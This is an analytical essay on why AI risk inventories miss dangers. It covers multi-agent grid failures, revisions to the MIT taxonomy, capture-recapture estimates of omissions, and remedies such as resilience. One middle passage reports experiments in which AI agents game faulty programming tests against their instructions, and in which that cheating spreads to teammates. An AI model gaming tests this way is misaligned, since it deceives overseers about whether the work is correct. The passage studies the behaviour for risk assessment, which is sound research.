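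AI agents that trade electricity at the same time could endanger a power grid. Suppose a million homes have batteries that each charge at 5 kilowatts, and an AI agent in each home buys electricity when it is cheap. If the agents all expect the lowest price at 2 a.m., they start charging at the same moment and add 5 gigawatts of demand, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The price jumps, so they all stop, and the price falls again. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, and swings this large could make protective equipment disconnect power stations until the grid fails.

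This danger would be hard to find by going through an inventory one entry at a time. As with the chatbots that overload the ambulance service, testing a single agent would reveal nothing wrong. A financial regulator might see only an unusually volatile market, and an energy regulator who inspected the equipment would find it in good order. Somebody would have to study the market and the grid together to detect the danger.

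These are constructed scenarios, so they show what could happen but not how likely it is. Grid operators also have long experience with many people using electricity at the same time. When England's World Cup semi-final ended in 1990, British demand rose by about 2,800 megawatts as viewers switched on their kettles, but there was no blackout. However, the operators knew when the match was, whereas AI agents might all react to a price or a rumour that nobody had expected.

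Darius and colleagues point out that some patterns of risk may belong to a single domain, while others appear in several. Pandemics and computer viruses, for example, spread in similar ways. An easy way to look for gaps may therefore be to ask whether each known way of failing in one domain could also occur in another. Economists have long studied panics among traders, and the idea needs only a small change to apply to household batteries.

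Overlapping entries cause a different problem. *Fault trees*, the original 1978 paper, reports that people thought a branch was more important when they saw it split into two. A danger that appears under two headings may therefore get more attention than it deserves. AI-assisted bioweapons may be an example, since they fit under two headings in the MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy.

### How a list ages

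The first version of the MIT taxonomy, in 2024, had 23 subdomains, none of which covered dangers that arise when AI systems interact. The team later added "multi-agent risks", which covers conflict, collusion, failures that cascade from one agent to the next, and a lack of trust between agents. In the 2025 version by Slattery and colleagues, only about three of the 65 source documents (5 percent) mention these risks, but the risks make up about 50 of the 1,612 catalogued entries (3 percent), so a few specialised documents supplied nearly all of the material. The first version missed the danger because its sources covered it too little, even though trading programs had already helped cause the share crash of May 2010.

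The experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) show why the late entry was worth adding. AI agents received programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. But when agents that rarely cheated alone saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

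Some of the extra cheating in teams came from the instructions rather than from copying. In one experiment, 33 percent of team members cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. The researchers traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When they gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated. Without this comparison, they could easily have blamed the whole increase on teamwork.

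The MIT taxonomy also mentions this sort of cheating under "AI pursuing its own goals". A company that had only that entry would probably have tested one agent at a time, found that 7 percent cheated, and perhaps accepted that rate. The entry for multi-agent risks prompts people to test several agents together. The MIT team had added it well over a year before these experiments, so in this case revising the taxonomy worked. But multi-agent risks are still among the subjects that AI laws and policies cover least.

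Entries can also go out of date while their headings still look current. The 2025 taxonomy's example of AI-developed cyber weapons is cheaper and more effective malware. By the end of 2026, AI models had taken over a well-defended simulated network without human help and found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Both would fit under "cyberattacks", but an organisation that had prepared only for cheaper malware would not be ready for either.

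Inventories of AI risk probably go out of date faster than most other risk inventories. A fault tree for a car stays accurate as long as the car's design stays the same, but Wisakanto and colleagues observe that an AI system can discover ways to fail that aren't in any diagram, and that its behaviour can change whenever its developer retrains it.

### Checking old lists against later events

One way to test an inventory is to take the version from a given date and compare it with the serious incidents that have happened since. People who didn't write the inventory try to match each incident to an entry. The share of incidents they can't match is a rough measure of what the inventory missed.

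The result depends a lot on how strict the matching is. A generous judge would match the cryptographic weaknesses to the MIT taxonomy's entry on cyberattacks. A stricter judge would count a match only if the entry gave readers a reason to take the right precaution. This entry would fail, because a bank that read about cheap malware would have had no reason to replace its encryption. Judges will usually be too generous, because almost any vague phrase looks like a warning once they know what happened. Testers could measure this by mixing in invented incidents. If the judges matched those as easily as the real ones, the entries would be too vague to test.

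This method also provides little evidence about catastrophes, since nearly all recorded incidents are small. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that managers on flood plains seemed to assume they could lose no more than they had in recent floods.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If the second batch includes 60 percent of the marked fish, it probably includes about 60 percent of all the fish. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works for lists of dangers if two teams make their lists independently.

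Suppose one team lists 20 dangers, another lists 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 percent, so its own 15 should be about 60 percent of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together, the teams name 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 dangers, so about 2 are probably missing from both lists. The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. The 95 percent range for the total reaches about 28, so anywhere from none to about five could be missing.

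The estimate is too low if one team copies from the other. Suppose the second team reads the first team's list and adds the 8 dangers it had missed. It now has 23 entries, which include all 20 of the first team's:

estimated total = 20 × 23 / 20 = 23

The teams still name the same 23 dangers and miss the same 2, but the calculation now implies that they have found them all. Many published AI inventories borrow from earlier ones, so applying the calculation to any two of them would probably overstate their completeness.

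Two teams can share a blind spot even if neither copies the other. If there are 15 more dangers that neither team could have imagined, their lists stay the same, and the estimate is still 25 when the true total is 40. Capture-recapture therefore estimates how many dangers people like those on the two teams could think of, which may be far fewer than exist.

Other problems push the estimate up. If a team of biologists and a team of economists shared only 3 entries, the formula would give a total of 100, mostly because the teams had looked in different places. Somebody also has to decide whether entries match, such as one team's "rigged elections" and the other's "permanent authoritarian rule". The estimate would rise to 30 with 10 matches instead of 12, and fall to about 21 with 14.

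A fair trial would give both teams the same mix of professions, keep them from reading published inventories, and settle beforehand how broad an entry should be. People outside both teams would then match the entries. For the main AI inventories, this would take perhaps only a few weeks of experts' time.

An even easier test would copy the car experiment. When asking reviewers whether an inventory is complete, its makers could give some of them a version without finance and elections. If those reviewers approved the shortened list, the others' approval of the full list would be very weak evidence that it is complete.

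These tests are best at finding what Wisakanto and colleagues call "unknown knowns", dangers that an assessment overlooks because of blind spots in its method. They are much worse at finding "unknown unknowns", which nobody has foreseen. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving a generous margin for these in any estimate of total risk. This is sensible, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. In 1978, a committee that reviewed a major American study of nuclear reactor accidents had the same difficulty. It was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but it couldn't say by how much.

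### Remedies and their costs

Scheduled revision is the most obvious remedy. A fixed date makes somebody look at the list even when nothing has gone wrong, but a yearly review may be too slow for AI. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models went from beating a weakly defended network to beating a much harder one within a year. It would probably be better to also start a review whenever a model passes a test that no earlier model could.

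Every revision of an inventory makes it harder to compare one year with the next. The AI Incident Database, for example, still uses the 23-subdomain version of the MIT taxonomy, so its labels can't show whether multi-agent incidents are becoming more common. If the inventory is part of a law, companies have to redo their tests after each change, and lobbyists get a regular chance to have entries removed.

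**A catch-all entry**, such as "other harms of similar severity", covers dangers that nobody has named. In law, its main drawback is that companies can't be sure what they have to do. The car experiment suggests that people also underestimate how much belongs in such an entry. The students had a catch-all branch and still put only a small part of the missing causes there. A government that asks its departments to divide a budget among named risks and "other" will probably get too small a figure for "other". It could instead set aside a fixed share, perhaps a tenth, before anyone sees the list. However, money without a named purpose is easy to waste and is often the first thing a finance ministry cuts.

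**Outside challenge** means asking people who didn't make the list to look for what it leaves out. Ambulance dispatchers, grid engineers and insurance investigators know how their own services fail, and most have probably never read a paper on AI risk. Paying them for each serious omission they find would give them a reason to disagree with the list's makers.

The main risk of adding speculative entries to an inventory is false alarms. In the 1970s, geneticists warned the public about hypothetical dangers from newly created organisms. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, people praised the geneticists at first, but the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. Much of the debate lost sight of the fact that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists were eventually vilified. Slovic and colleagues say that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it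 seem more likely, whatever the evidence. People who add speculative entries should therefore label them clearly, and may have to keep a few confidential to avoid giving attackers ideas.

**General resilience** depends least on having a good list. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should do more to reduce harm from AI capabilities that are already available. They describe three points at which to act, using cyberattacks on infrastructure as an example. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, such as through international agreements to prosecute attackers. *Defence* stops the use from succeeding, such as with better security software. *Remedy* limits the damage after an attack succeeds, such as with spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

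Measures that act later require less knowledge of the threat. To deter attackers, a government needs some idea of who they are and what they might do. Spare transformers are useful whether the damage came from a cyberattack, a storm, or a million batteries charging at once. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that controlling AI developers gets harder as training becomes cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

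Resilience still requires some kind of list. Bernardi and colleagues recommend starting from a particular use, harm or impact, and a government has to decide whether to buy electrical transformers or hospital beds. But a list of what people can't do without goes out of date more slowly than one of possible AI harms.

Spare capacity costs money every year, even when nobody needs it. It can also encourage people to take more risks. Slovic and colleagues report that American dams and levees made floods rarer, but so many people then built on the flood plains that average yearly losses rose. Companies might likewise connect AI agents to the power grid more readily if they knew the government had paid for backups.

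Resilience is least useful against disasters that destroy people's ability to recover. Bernardi and colleagues suggest rerunning an election in extreme cases of manipulation, but a government that has abolished elections would not allow this, and no recovery plan can help after human extinction. Leaving one of these dangers out of an inventory does more harm than leaving out a blackout, so the people who maintain inventories should look mostly for missing harms that nobody could undo.
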